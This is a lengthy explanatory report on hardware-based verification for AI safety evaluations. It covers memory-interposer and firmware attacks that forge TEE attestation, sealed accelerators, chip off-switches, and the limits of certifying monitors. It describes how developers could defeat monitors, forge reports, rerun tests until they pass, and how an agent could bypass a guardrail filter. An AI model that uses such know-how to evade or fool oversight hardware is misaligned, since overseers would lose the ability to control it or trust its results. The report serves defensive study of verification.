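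This works well for small amounts of memory. Each extra level of the tree lets the processor protect eight times as much memory, but also makes it fetch more data to check what it reads. Server SGX raised the limit from 512 megabytes to a terabyte, a factor of 2,048, which would have taken four more levels. Johnson and colleagues removed the tree instead, leaving only the small delay for encryption. This sacrificed freshness, which *SecScale* (2024) calls a key security guarantee. *SecScale* proposes a faster design that restores it.

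The same change introduced another weakness. The PC version encrypted data differently each time it wrote to memory. On servers, the encrypted text depends only on the data, the key and the address, so writing the same value to the same address twice produces the same encrypted text. An observer can see when a value recurs, even though they can't read it directly.

### Boards between the memory and the processor

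A memory interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot on the motherboard. A passive one only records what passes through, while an active one interferes with it.

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue developed WireTap, a passive attack on SGX servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. They compiled a dictionary of encrypted values whose contents they already knew, then looked up the values that appeared while the processor was using its attestation key. They extracted the key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. Keysight (2025) puts the attack's cost at about $1,000.

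Battering RAM, an active attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a board that cost less than 50 dollars. The board made two addresses point to the same memory, which let an attacker capture encrypted data and replay it elsewhere. Intel's trusted firmware checks for such duplicate addresses at start-up, but the board created them only after that check had finished. Keysight reports that the researchers could read and write SGX memory at will and falsify attestation on SEV-SNP. KU Leuven quotes team member Jo Van Bulck as saying that limited physical access to the motherboard is enough.

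In October 2025 the WireTap group extended its method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. An earlier study had estimated that equipment for such attacks cost around 170,000 dollars. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports spending under 1,000 dollars, using second-hand instruments, tweezers and simple soldering irons. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that the attacker must also compromise the operating system. That is a real obstacle for an outsider with physical access, but a server's owner already controls its operating system.

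Chuang and colleagues extracted the certification key from an Intel server with all its security updates. They could then sign reports for any computer, including one with no protection. They also passed off a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, without needing to break the GPU's fused key. This let them run a language-model application outside any TEE while passing Nvidia's check.

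On AMD, the team recovered signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. The program's signing code took the same time whatever the key, which is the standard defence against leaks like Minerva. That defence didn't help because the team read memory rather than timing the signature. AMD's newest processors can hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but not from a board in the memory slot.

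One of the team's targets was Secret, a blockchain network whose machines all held the same master key inside SGX. The researchers could read the whole network's confidential data by breaking into one machine.

### Fabricked: firmware that diverts the writes

Fabricked attacks AMD's SEV-SNP through software, so AMD can't dismiss it as a physical attack. When an AMD server starts, the security processor writes a table in main memory that controls who may access each page. The motherboard's firmware configures some of the routing inside the processor, and Schlüter and colleagues found that malicious firmware could divert the security processor's writes so that the table never received its secure settings. SEV-SNP still started, with no sign of a fault.

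With control of the table, they could carry out two attacks that matter for an AI test. The first switched a virtual machine into debug mode after it had passed attestation, which opened its memory to the hypervisor. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success, and over 1,006 trials the attack took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds. The second started an altered virtual machine and replaced its recorded measurement with that of the approved one, and it worked every time.

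The team traces the flaw to a security processor that did not check whether the firmware had locked the routing settings, and to hardware that applied the wrong routing rules to that processor's writes. AMD acknowledged the vulnerability, and Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the company issued corrected firmware for three processor generations, Zen 3 to Zen 5, though the researchers had tested only Zen 5. An evaluator can reasonably rule out this attack by requiring an attestation report that shows the corrected version.

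Undiscovered flaws remain a concern, because researchers have found several in SEV-SNP in a short time. *RMPocalypse* corrupts the same table during start-up. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) tricks the security processor through the same internal connections, and *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues) uses a different part of the processor to alter how a protected program runs.

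This list doesn't establish that Intel's processors are safer. Schlüter and colleagues considered testing Intel too but found the relevant checks proprietary and undocumented. They chose AMD partly because it publishes more of its code. Google reviewers of Intel's TDX considered malicious start-up firmware and found no weakness, but they also complained about missing specifications and source code.

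### DDRop: hardware that discards the writes

In September 2026, researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed DDRop, which has much the same effect on Intel's TDX as Fabricked has on AMD. Its interposer drops selected writes to DDR5 memory without alerting the processor. For instance, if the processor tries to blank a page before using it, the page keeps whatever the attacker left there. The processor can't detect this because it doesn't check whether the data it reads is what it last wrote.

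*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) itemises the parts for one set of its DDR5 interposer hardware, which cost 159 dollars when the team ordered enough for ten sets. That excludes labour and research, but the team has published the designs and firmware. An attacker has to visit the server once, for a few minutes, and can do everything else through software. DDRop runs the memory at full speed, whereas earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow it down, which might have made them detectable.

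On TDX, the attack gives a confidential virtual machine access to any address in the server's memory. An attacker can start a virtual machine with a hidden backdoor and replace its recorded measurement with the measurement of an approved machine. TDX then signs a valid report showing the approved measurement, even though the backdoored software is running. Replacing the keys would not help, because none were stolen.

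In response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel had recommended a stronger memory-integrity mode on its newer processors as extra protection against double addresses. This mode only partly protects against DDRop. It prevents an attacker from tampering with someone else's virtual machine, but not from forging the measurement of their own. An AI developer running a test on its own server would start the virtual machine itself, so the mode would not prevent it from forging the measurement.

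The effect on AMD is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, which adds that a simple software patch is not feasible for either company. The five attacks compare as follows:

| Attack | Missing guarantee | Access needed | Equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, 2025 | Encryption that varies with each write | A DDR4 memory slot | About $1,000 | Attestation key from an SGX server |
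| Battering RAM, 2025 | Integrity and freshness | A DDR4 memory slot | Under $50 | Control of SGX memory, and false attestation on SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Encryption that varies with each write | A DDR5 memory slot and the operating system | Under $1,000 | Forged reports for SGX and TDX, Nvidia's check passed without protection, and signing keys from SEV-SNP |
| Fabricked, 2026 | A check that the security processor's writes arrive | Start-up firmware and hypervisor, no physical access | None | Control of SEV-SNP memory and false attestation |
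| DDRop, 2026 | Freshness | A few minutes at a DDR5 memory slot, then the hypervisor and firmware | $159 | Control of TDX memory and false attestation, with less effect on SEV-SNP |

The EU's scoring table for chips fits TEEs poorly, but it shows roughly how far these processors are from the top rating, AVA_VAN.5, which requires 31 points. If DDRop took several kinds of expert more than four months to devise (13 points) and takes a proficient person up to a day to repeat (5 points), it scores 18 points before equipment is counted. Tools in this price range normally count as standard equipment, which adds 3 points over the two phases, for a total of 21. If a laboratory treated the custom board as bespoke, the total would be 29. Both totals are below 31, so an evaluation that included physical attacks on memory would probably fail the processor at AVA_VAN.5.

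### A genuine report from the wrong machine

An evaluator can also receive a genuine attestation report and still send the test to the wrong computer. Web browsers and servers encrypt their connections with a protocol called TLS. Attested TLS adds an attestation report so that the client can check what software the server is running. In a relay attack, a malicious machine forwards a legitimate machine's report. The report passes the client's checks, so the client encrypts its data for the malicious machine.

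An attestation report identifies the software but not where it is running. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden examined seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented relay attacks, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The affected systems include Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp, and Edgeless Systems' Contrast.

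In a safety check, the evaluator's secret questions could then go to an ordinary server where the developer can read them. Schnabl and colleagues' protocol makes this harder by having the evaluator encrypt the test for a new key named in the report. But the protocol depends on the private half of that key staying inside the TEE, and an interposer attack may be able to extract it.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes a more direct remedy called TLSLatch. The server must prove that the key material for the current connection came from inside the protected virtual machine, and the client withholds its data until it has checked the proof. The prototype ran on a processor from Hygon, a Chinese manufacturer, rather than one from Intel or AMD. Given the seven failures, an evaluator should probably wait for outsiders to examine this method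 before relying on it.

### Can the data centre take care of physical security?

Intel and AMD have not treated the interposer attacks as flaws they need to fix. Intel declined to issue a vulnerability number for WireTap and Battering RAM because it had never claimed to prevent such attacks. Intel took the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD planned no mitigation for the TEE.fail attack either. Both companies also place DDRop outside their threat models. Intel advises anyone relying on a processor to find out how well its owner physically protects it, and suggests that owners identify which machines are theirs.

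*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) shows how owners could vouch for their processors for the main types of trusted execution environment (TEE). Every processor has a unique identifier, which appears in its attestation report or in the certificates that come with the report. The organisation that owns the processor signs a certificate containing that identifier. A customer checks the report as usual and then checks that the two identifiers match. In Sakurai's tests, the extra step took only a few milliseconds. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD offers registered cloud companies a special signing key.

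This is a good answer for a customer such as a hospital that rents servers from a large cloud company. The hospital mainly fears hackers and other customers, and it trusts the company to keep intruders away from the racks. The certificate stops a criminal with a compromised server at home from passing it off as one of the company's. If an attacker gets hold of one of the company's processors, the company can revoke that processor's certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD.

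But Sakurai leaves out attackers who have physical access to the organisation's own machines. If an AI developer owns the data centre, the certificate proves only that the server belongs to the party under suspicion. The developer can open any server and controls the firmware and the hypervisor, so it needs only $159 worth of parts to carry out DDRop.

For the Gemini pilot, Trask and colleagues assumed that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would not collude. That assumption no longer protects the evaluator if the cloud company can forge a report with an interposer, because it then doesn't need the manufacturer's help. There is no evidence that Google did anything like this.

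Intel published the limits of its server memory protection four years before WireTap, in a paper by Johnson and colleagues. But Johnson and colleagues also wrote that cloud companies would like to tell their customers "you don't have to trust us". De Meulemeester and colleagues similarly describe confidential computing as protection even from the cloud provider. Both descriptions are accurate if the provider attacks only through software. Chuang and colleagues found that many people who build on TEEs have overlooked this condition and use them because they don't trust the operator.

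New processors could restore freshness and vary the encryption, but Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot update existing processors to vary the encryption. They expect interposers to remain a threat for the foreseeable future.

If the server sat in the evaluator's building, the evaluator could use the same board to steal the developer's weights. A building that belongs to neither side would be better if both trusted its staff, but De Meulemeester and colleagues warn that technicians, suppliers or a government with legal powers could also gain access to a server. Rival states would have particular trouble agreeing on a location. They could instead guard the server jointly, or put it in an enclosure that keeps both away from the memory slots.

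## Can an AI accelerator be sealed against tampering?

An interposer attack requires physical access to a server's memory slots. Petrie and colleagues propose a design called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which seals AI accelerators so that the owner cannot reach anything inside without leaving traces, losing the keys or disabling the chips. A "guarantee processor" monitors the accelerator's activity and checks it against agreed rules. A secure enclosure surrounds the guarantee processor, the accelerator and the accelerator's memory.

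Petrie and Aarne prefer a version in which all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor, an arrangement they call an interlock. The processor can then record the traffic, block it, or encrypt it before it leaves the enclosure, and nobody has to trust the accelerator's internal workings. The processor could also sign a statement that a training run stayed below a computing limit without disclosing exactly how much computing the run used.

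They suggest building the interlock into the network interface controller, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre, because a data-centre company can swap this part for its own model. But in Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 accelerators, the accelerators also exchange data over separate NVLink connections that bypass the controller. The controller could read the accelerators' memory to check this data, although Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker might be able to fake those readings.

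### When a broken seal is enough

Tamper evidence can be enough when a guarantee concerns past events, because inspectors who find a broken seal can reject the machine's past records. Petrie and Aarne want tampering with a large number of devices to be impossible to hide. That standard suits claims about training, which takes thousands of chips. But a test score can come from a single machine, so one undetected opening may be enough to forge it.

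For guarantees about the future, such as a promise not to train models above a certain size, the enclosure has to disable the accelerator permanently before anyone can bypass the guarantee processor. Evidence of tampering is not enough, because broken seals don't deter a state that has openly left the agreement.

Petrie and Aarne list several ways to disable a chip. Charged capacitors could send a damaging voltage through it, which might work on existing accelerators. Antifuses, tiny connections that close permanently under a high voltage, would be more thorough, but the chip's designer would have to spread thousands or millions of them through the circuit. A more experimental option is a layer of reactive material that burns out the chip.

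A less destructive method is to encrypt firmware the accelerator needs to run, using the key from a PUF enclosure. But a single leaked copy of the firmware could unlock every accelerator, and one rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak it.

A rival that learned to trigger a disabling mechanism could also use it to shut down a whole data centre. Petrie and colleagues therefore propose keeping the alarm and the response separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could set them off remotely.

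### Getting the heat out

An accelerator would overheat in the solid potting that surrounds IBM's security modules, because a chip like Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to let the heat cross the boundary:

- The boundary could run between the chip and its cooling plate. It would then have to be very thin and conduct heat very well, which leaves little room for sensors.
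- Air could flow through metal-coated foam that gives no straight line of sight into the enclosure. Radio sensors would check that nobody had changed the foam's shape.
- Pipes could carry liquid coolant through the wall, perhaps with a similar protective layer across the opening.
- The coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall.

The closed loop is attractive because no coolant crosses the boundary. But a leak or blockage inside would be difficult to repair without breaking the seal. Petrie and Aarne give no measurements for any of these options, so it is uncertain how much each would weaken security.

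### Replacing failed parts

For security, nobody should open an enclosure once it is closed, but accelerators fail often enough to make this difficult. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems.

That is about one interruption per chip every five years. At the same rate, a tray of four accelerators would have one about every 15 months, and a rack of 72 would have one every 26 days. These figures overstate the need for repairs, because some interruptions had other causes and not every hardware fault requires a new part. Even so, a sealed rack would probably need repairs during its working life.

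One answer is to seal spare accelerators inside. Adding four spares to a rack of 72 would increase the number of accelerators by almost 6%. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers might accept a cost increase of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with strong political support. Spares also work better in some networks than others. The NVL72 connects its accelerators through central switches, so it can work around a failed one fairly easily. Google's accelerators form a grid, where a single failure makes data harder to route.

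The alternative is to open the enclosure under supervision and reseal it. The inspectors would need to understand the repair well enough to notice if the engineer was doing something else.

### How much to put inside

A larger enclosure is usually quicker to deploy, because it can follow the standard dimensions of a tray or rack and doesn't have to fit closely around one type of chip. But it has more surface to defend, and a single breach exposes more accelerators.

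The boundary also determines how much data needs encryption. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting all traffic between an H100 and its memory would take about 11% of the chip's computing power, compared with 3% for NVLink traffic and 0.5% for traffic to the wider network. An enclosure that left the memory outside would therefore need much more computing power for encryption than one around a whole rack, which would only need to encrypt the traffic leaving the rack. Dedicated circuits might reduce this overhead.

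| Boundary | Attack surface | Servicing | Speed of deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Smallest, and tampering needs very precise tools, but connections outside the chip need separate protection | Replace the whole chip | Slowest, because the manufacturer has to change the design |
| Board | Small, and can include the accelerator's memory | Replace the board when a part fails | Needs a separate design for each type of board |
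| Tray | Larger, but can also cover the server processor and its memory slots | An interruption about every 15 months for four accelerators | Faster, using standard dimensions |
| Rack | One breach exposes up to 72 accelerators | An interruption about every 26 days, so it needs spares or supervised repairs | Faster, using standard dimensions |
| Building | Every door, worker and delivery | Ordinary repairs, which someone has to watch | Fastest, since data centres already have locks and cameras |

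Sealing a tray looks like a reasonable compromise for checking test results. It would put the memory slots behind the seal, which would make interposer attacks much harder. Replacing a tray now and then is also easier than replacing a rack.

A small enclosure can also sit inside a larger one. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for secure buildings with controlled entrances, shielded racks for the most sensitive systems, and accelerators that protect a model even if someone attacks the hardware. These measures protect a developer's model from thieves, but they would do less for an evaluator who suspected the developer, because the developer would control who gets in.

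### Thousands of switches inside the chip

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a design that does not depend on an enclosure. The chip's designer scatters thousands of small "security blocks" through the accelerator, and each one controls a simple but essential operation, such as sending data left or right. The blocks work as follows:

1. When the chip is switched on, each block has a usage allowance of zero. It generates a random nonce.
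2. The owner sends the nonces to an authoriser, which could be a regulator or a group of states. The authoriser signs a licence for each nonce.
3. Each block checks its licence against a public key built into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the block increases its allowance.
4. The allowance falls by one with each operation. When it reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

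The blocks can switch the chip off without receiving a signal, so keeping a stolen chip offline doesn't help the thief. Old licences can't be reused because each one works only for a particular nonce. Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors.

An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the operations they control. Reading the public key out of the chip wouldn't help, because the key isn't secret. Cutting and rewiring the blocks would also be difficult, because the newest accelerators have features smaller than most common focused ion beam tools can edit accurately. Petrie would place the security transistors right beside the essential ones, so that a mistake would ruin the chip. Some blocks could use different cryptography, or none, in case an attacker found a flaw in one method.

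The off-switch and flexHEG protect against different attackers. The off-switch is meant to stop someone who has obtained 10,000 or more chips and wants to run them without permission. Petrie's main example is a secret project with a billion dollars and no state backing, and the more ambitious goal is to withstand a state that openly attacks its own chips. The off-switch does not stop a licensed owner from lying about what a chip has computed, because its blocks do not record it. FlexHEG is meant to stop an owner who is allowed to use the accelerator but might falsify its records or steal the keys and models inside. But an attacker who gets through the enclosure unnoticed has only one guarantee processor left to defeat.

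In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block leave enough room for defences against side channels and fault injection. The side-channel objection matters little for Petrie's main design, whose blocks hold no secret key, but it does apply to the variants that store one. Fault injection is a concern for all of them, because a well-timed glitch might make a block accept a false licence or miscount its allowance. Petrie answers that an attacker would have to succeed thousands of times on each chip, against blocks that make their checks at random moments.

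The most valuable secret in this system is the authoriser's signing key, since anyone who stole it could license every chip. Petrie recommends keeping it in certified hardware security modules (HSMs) and requiring several parties to approve its use. HSM certificates already cover a similar use, because the module would belong to the authoriser and not to the party suspected of cheating.

### Three tiers of attacker

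Ansari divides the attackers of such hardware into three tiers:

- Commercial companies would mostly avoid physical attacks. They would look for weak firmware, exploit flaws in the licence checks, or disguise their computing to fool the monitor. Existing techniques such as signed firmware can in principle stop them.
- Well-funded groups without a state behind them could measure side channels and inject faults with equipment on the open market, but only on selected devices.
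- States could edit circuits, probe the wiring and reverse-engineer whole chips. Ansari thinks they could not afford to do this to thousands of chips one by one, and worries more about a backdoor that a state plants in the design or the factory, which would reach every chip produced.

Ansari concludes that hardware must make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and private groups, and must ensure that tampering by a state leaves evidence.

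The description of companies looks too optimistic now that DDRop has made a physical attack so cheap. The need for secrecy might not deter a company either. Petrie and Aarne point to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees helped modify cars to pass tests.

Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and are less sure than Ansari that states can't do it in bulk. They imagine a state that, having openly broken a treaty, assigns thousands of experts to the problem and then sets up a routine process for disabling the guarantee mechanism in one accelerator after another. Whether the state could afford this depends on how long each chip takes and how many chips the process ruins, and nobody has published those figures. A state may need to modify thousands or millions of devices to escape a limit on training, but may need to open only one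 to get a model's weights.

### What researchers have built and tested

No one seems to have published a test of a complete sealed accelerator, with its guarantee processor, cooling and tamper response all working together, although researchers have tried out some of the parts. Ansari rates both flexHEG and embedded off-switches as needing research and development, meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototypes.

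Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that measures an accelerator's power use in detail. Power readings are hard to falsify without physical changes and could help identify what kind of work the chip is doing. The prototype is a monitor, and a usable version would still need an enclosure to protect its sensor.

*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025), a conference talk, describes tests of one possible tamper response, destroying the chip with small explosive charges. Of eight attempts on the Nvidia P100, an older data-centre GPU, four destroyed the chip, one only knocked it loose, and three left it intact or had no clear effect. The results depended heavily on how the charges were arranged. The team set off the charges itself and left connecting them to a tamper sensor for later work. A product would also have to comply with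 rules on storing, shipping and handling explosives, and data-centre staff would have to be willing to work beside it.

*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) reports that an earlier radio system could detect tampering across an entire 19-inch server under realistic conditions. This is encouraging for tray-sized enclosures, but it does not show that the method works around liquid-cooled accelerators. The start-up TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware. In a job notice, jonathan h claims that its product prevents even nanometre-scale changes to chips, which is a much stronger claim than any public test supports.

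Encryption between accelerators is more advanced. Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025 that Nvidia's confidential computing did not yet support several servers working together. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72, which Nvidia announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 processors. Such encryption is one of the functions flexHEG needs, but it does not stop an owner from opening the rack.

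### How long deployment would take

Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in flexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in leading AI development. They add together two periods:

- Manufacturers would need roughly 1 to 4 years to change all the leading designs.
- The older accelerators would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to become too weak for leading work, according to data from the research institute Epoch AI.

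If a manufacturer began serious work in October 2026, the change would be complete between mid-2030 and late 2034. This estimate assumes that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips keeps growing at its recent pace, by a factor of about 2.3 a year. If growth slowed, the old chips would stay useful for longer. In either case, someone could still use them for smaller models.

An add-on could arrive sooner than built-in hardware. Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure for existing data centres could be ready within one to three years, and the full system within two to four if it proved easy to fit. They estimate that developing the full system would cost between 10 and 100 million dollars. They originally aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the big data centres planned for this decade. Even if manufacturers had started in April 2025, when the proposal appeared,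 built-in hardware would have missed that goal by about a year or more, based on their estimate.

### Whether an existing scheme could certify it

Petrie and Aarne suggest that a process similar to FIPS 140-3 could assess the guarantee processor. A laboratory could probably treat the processor as a cryptographic module and check that opening the enclosure erases its keys. FIPS 140-3 has no test for whether the accelerator also stops working, or whether the processor's readings are accurate.

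Common Criteria is more flexible, because a protection profile can name the owner as an attacker and require disabling the accelerator. The EU's scoring rules for hardware in security boxes would be a starting point for rating attacks. Someone would still have to write the profile and get agreement on tests for cooling openings, supervised repairs and the destruction of expensive chips. The UK government asks in its call for information, *Secure AI infrastructure*, how trusted computing for AI systems could be evaluated and compared, so the methods are evidently not settled.

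Frequent firmware updates would also quickly make a certificate for the whole device out of date. Petrie and colleagues suggest that guarantee processors might have to install new firmware every three months or stop the accelerator from operating. The certifier could instead cover only the enclosure, the start-up code and the update mechanism, but leaving out the software that applies the rules would reopen the gap that attackers used in IBM's 4758.

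## What can a certificate guarantee about keys, and what about a safety monitor?

For a device that only holds a key, a certificate can support the narrow claim that extracting the key from one more unit costs at least a certain amount. A laboratory can test this directly by putting a key in the device and seeing whether an attack extracts it. An AVA_VAN rating gives the result of such attempts, although in points rather than money.

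A certificate's guarantee about a key stops applying once the key leaves the certified device. A hardware security module (HSM) that protects a model's weights has to release the key, or the decrypted weights, to the machines that run the model. Anthropic has explored using a small trusted program to load its models, because not all accelerators fully support confidential computing. A certificate for the HSM would not cover that program.

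A safety monitor has to do more than keep its keys secret. A processor that enforces a computing limit, for example, must run unaltered code, receive every relevant reading, react before the accelerator passes the limit, and remain able to stop it. If the processor fails at any of these, the limit fails, even if every key is safe.

### Four requirements for a monitor

Certificates help most in showing that code is unaltered. A laboratory can check that a device refuses unsigned firmware and measures its software at startup. But the measurement covers only what the designers included. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security company's review of a service that summarises users' encrypted messages inside trusted execution environments (TEEs). The reviewers found 28 problems before the launch, eight of them severe.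 The service loaded some settings after the measurement, so an insider at Meta could have used them to run malicious code. The hypervisor could also have supplied a false description of the machine's hardware and accessed protected memory. In both cases the attestation would have remained valid.

Meta fixed 16 of the problems completely and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits attributes the flaws to how Meta built the service rather than to TEEs themselves, and expects other companies to make the same mistakes. A certificate for the processor would have been accurate throughout without revealing any of these flaws.

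It is harder to ensure that a monitor sees everything relevant. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for its operations, memory accesses and power use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates these counters the weakest option against a determined owner, because they were meant for debugging and firmware can access them. Software can also recognise AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic, with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested this method against an owner who disguises the training.

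Watching a model's internal calculations is possible but slows the model down. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports tests by the think tank Pour Demain on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. Confidential computing slowed the model by 6.7% in ordinary use and by 33% when an inspection tool was recording its internal activity. The tool makes the processor send the GPU many separate instructions instead of one prepared batch, and confidential computing encrypts each exchange. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the platform for the tests, and they expect a better-designed tool to avoid much of the delay.

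How long a monitor takes depends on what it checks. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) put an AI agent in a TEE with a public filter that checks its answers, and the TEE signs a statement that the filter ran. One filter, which checked facts by searching the web, took 20 seconds on average, while the agent took 2.4 seconds to write its answer. Some users might wait that long, but a monitor that took 20 seconds to judge an accelerator's work would have to let the work continue meanwhile. Certification laboratories do test one kind of reaction, the erasure of keys after an intrusion.

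Finally, it must be impossible to route work around the monitor. Jin and colleagues warn that if the agent can run commands inside the TEE, it might bypass the filter. They suggest letting developers supply only written instructions, not executable code. FlexHEG's guarantee processor addresses the same problem for an accelerator, but Ansari considers the total effect on performance an open question.

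| Requirement | Does a hardware certificate address it? |
|---|---|
| The key stays in the device | Yes, up to the attack potential that the laboratory tested |
| The monitor's code is unaltered | Partly. It can cover secure boot and measurement, but not software or settings outside the target of evaluation |
| The monitor sees all relevant inputs | Usually not. The security target would have to include the sensors and the wires from them |
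| The monitor acts in time | Only for the device's own tamper response, unless the security target also sets a time for stopping the accelerator |
| The monitor stays in the path of the computation | Usually not. A protection profile would have to require that bypassing the monitor disables the accelerator |

### The Mithril demonstration

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, and the start-up Mithril Security built a small working monitor. *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) describes a "custodian" who owns a valuable model and leases it to a "borrower". The borrower runs the model on its own server but must not be able to copy the weights. The custodian also wants to measure how much the borrower uses the model and be able to switch it off.

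According to Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute*, the system works as follows:

1. The borrower's server starts an Intel SGX enclave that contains the control software but no model.
2. The enclave sends an attestation report to the custodian's server. If the report is correct, the custodian sends the model in encrypted form.
3. Before answering each query, the enclave asks the custodian's server whether the user has any of their quota left.
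4. If the quota has run out, or the custodian has shut down its server, the enclave refuses the query.

The two organisations demonstrated the quota and the off-switch on COVIDNet, a medical imaging model. The monitor acts in time because it checks before every query. Queries must also pass through it, because only the enclave can decrypt the model. A borrower who destroys the monitor loses the model too, so the custodian's control depends mainly on keeping a secret, which is what certificates cover best.

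This works only if the suspected party doesn't already have the weights. An AI developer that trained the model could run another copy without the monitor. The demonstration also counted queries rather than calculations, so it would need a different meter to enforce a computing limit. And the model stops whenever the custodian's server is down, which would cut off honest users. The Future of Life Institute imagines the United States leasing models to its allies in this way, but an ally might hesitate to depend on a model that another country could switch off.

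The system assumes that nobody can read the enclave's memory or forge its attestation. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged that some hardware attacks still needed countermeasures, and that the system was too slow to deploy because it ran on ordinary processors instead of GPUs. Neither organisation's announcement gives a figure for the overhead. The WireTap and Battering RAM attacks later broke SGX on servers. A borrower with a forged attestation could get the custodian to send the model to an unprotected computer, then ignore the quota and the off-switch.

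Goudarzi, Aumaitre and Tofighi Shirazi of Quarkslab had reviewed BlindAI, the software on which the demonstration was built, and found only one minor vulnerability and seven points they classed as informational. The weakness was in the hardware, unlike in IBM's 4758.

### Signed test results

A 2025 prototype by Schnabl and colleagues showed that a developer and an evaluator could each send secret material to a TEE and get back a signed score. The paper's summary gives the cost as 21.7 times that of using an ordinary GPU, but the prices it lists imply about 48 times. The 21.7 figure matches the cost of running the model on a CPU without a TEE, so the TEE itself accounts for a factor of only about 2.2, and most of the rest comes from not using a GPU. Pour Demain's later tests suggest that a TEE with GPUs avoids nearly all of this overhead.

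Schnabl and colleagues trust Amazon, the maker of the TEE, and exclude attacks that only prevent the test from running. They include attackers with physical access and rely on memory encryption to stop them. Such attackers have since broken Intel's and AMD's TEEs, which they suggest as alternatives.

They also propose running the same test on several makers' TEEs, so that each party can choose which signature to trust. To fake the result, someone would then have to defeat every TEE that the parties trust. But each TEE holds a copy of the model and the questions, and a thief would need to defeat only one, so adding TEEs makes these secrets less safe.

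Google's Gemini pilot was mainly about secrecy. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the questions. An earlier trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had used only public material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, so a leak would have harmed nobody. The Gemini pilot put real secrets at risk, though the model was Flash Lite, a lightweight one whose theft would probably hurt Google much less than the theft of its best model.

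### What a genuine signature leaves open

A correctly signed score can come from a poor test. When Jin and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, a filter for harmful content, in their system, it caught 54% of the unsafe material, and 41% of its alarms were false. Their TEE could correctly certify that the filter had run on an answer that was still harmful. A dishonest developer could also study the public filter and find wording that gets past it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against presenting the signature as proof of safety. In their experiments, the filter ran on an outside company's servers, so the TEE certified only the program that called it.

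Scores also vary by chance. In the tests by Schnabl and colleagues, the compressed Llama model gave toxic answers 2.4% of the time in the TEE, and 2.0% and 1.7% in two runs outside it. They attribute the difference to randomness in how the model chooses its words. With 500 prompts, chance alone would typically move a rate of 2.4% by about 0.7 percentage points. If a rule allowed at most 2%, a developer could repeat the test, with a genuine signature on every run, until the model passed.

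Trask and colleagues cite a case of selective reporting in which a leading AI company privately tried 27 versions of a model on a public ranking site and published the best result. In their system, whoever starts the TEE can switch it off. To deter repeated attempts, the two sides could agree to record every test in a public log before it begins, so that the log includes tests that never finish.

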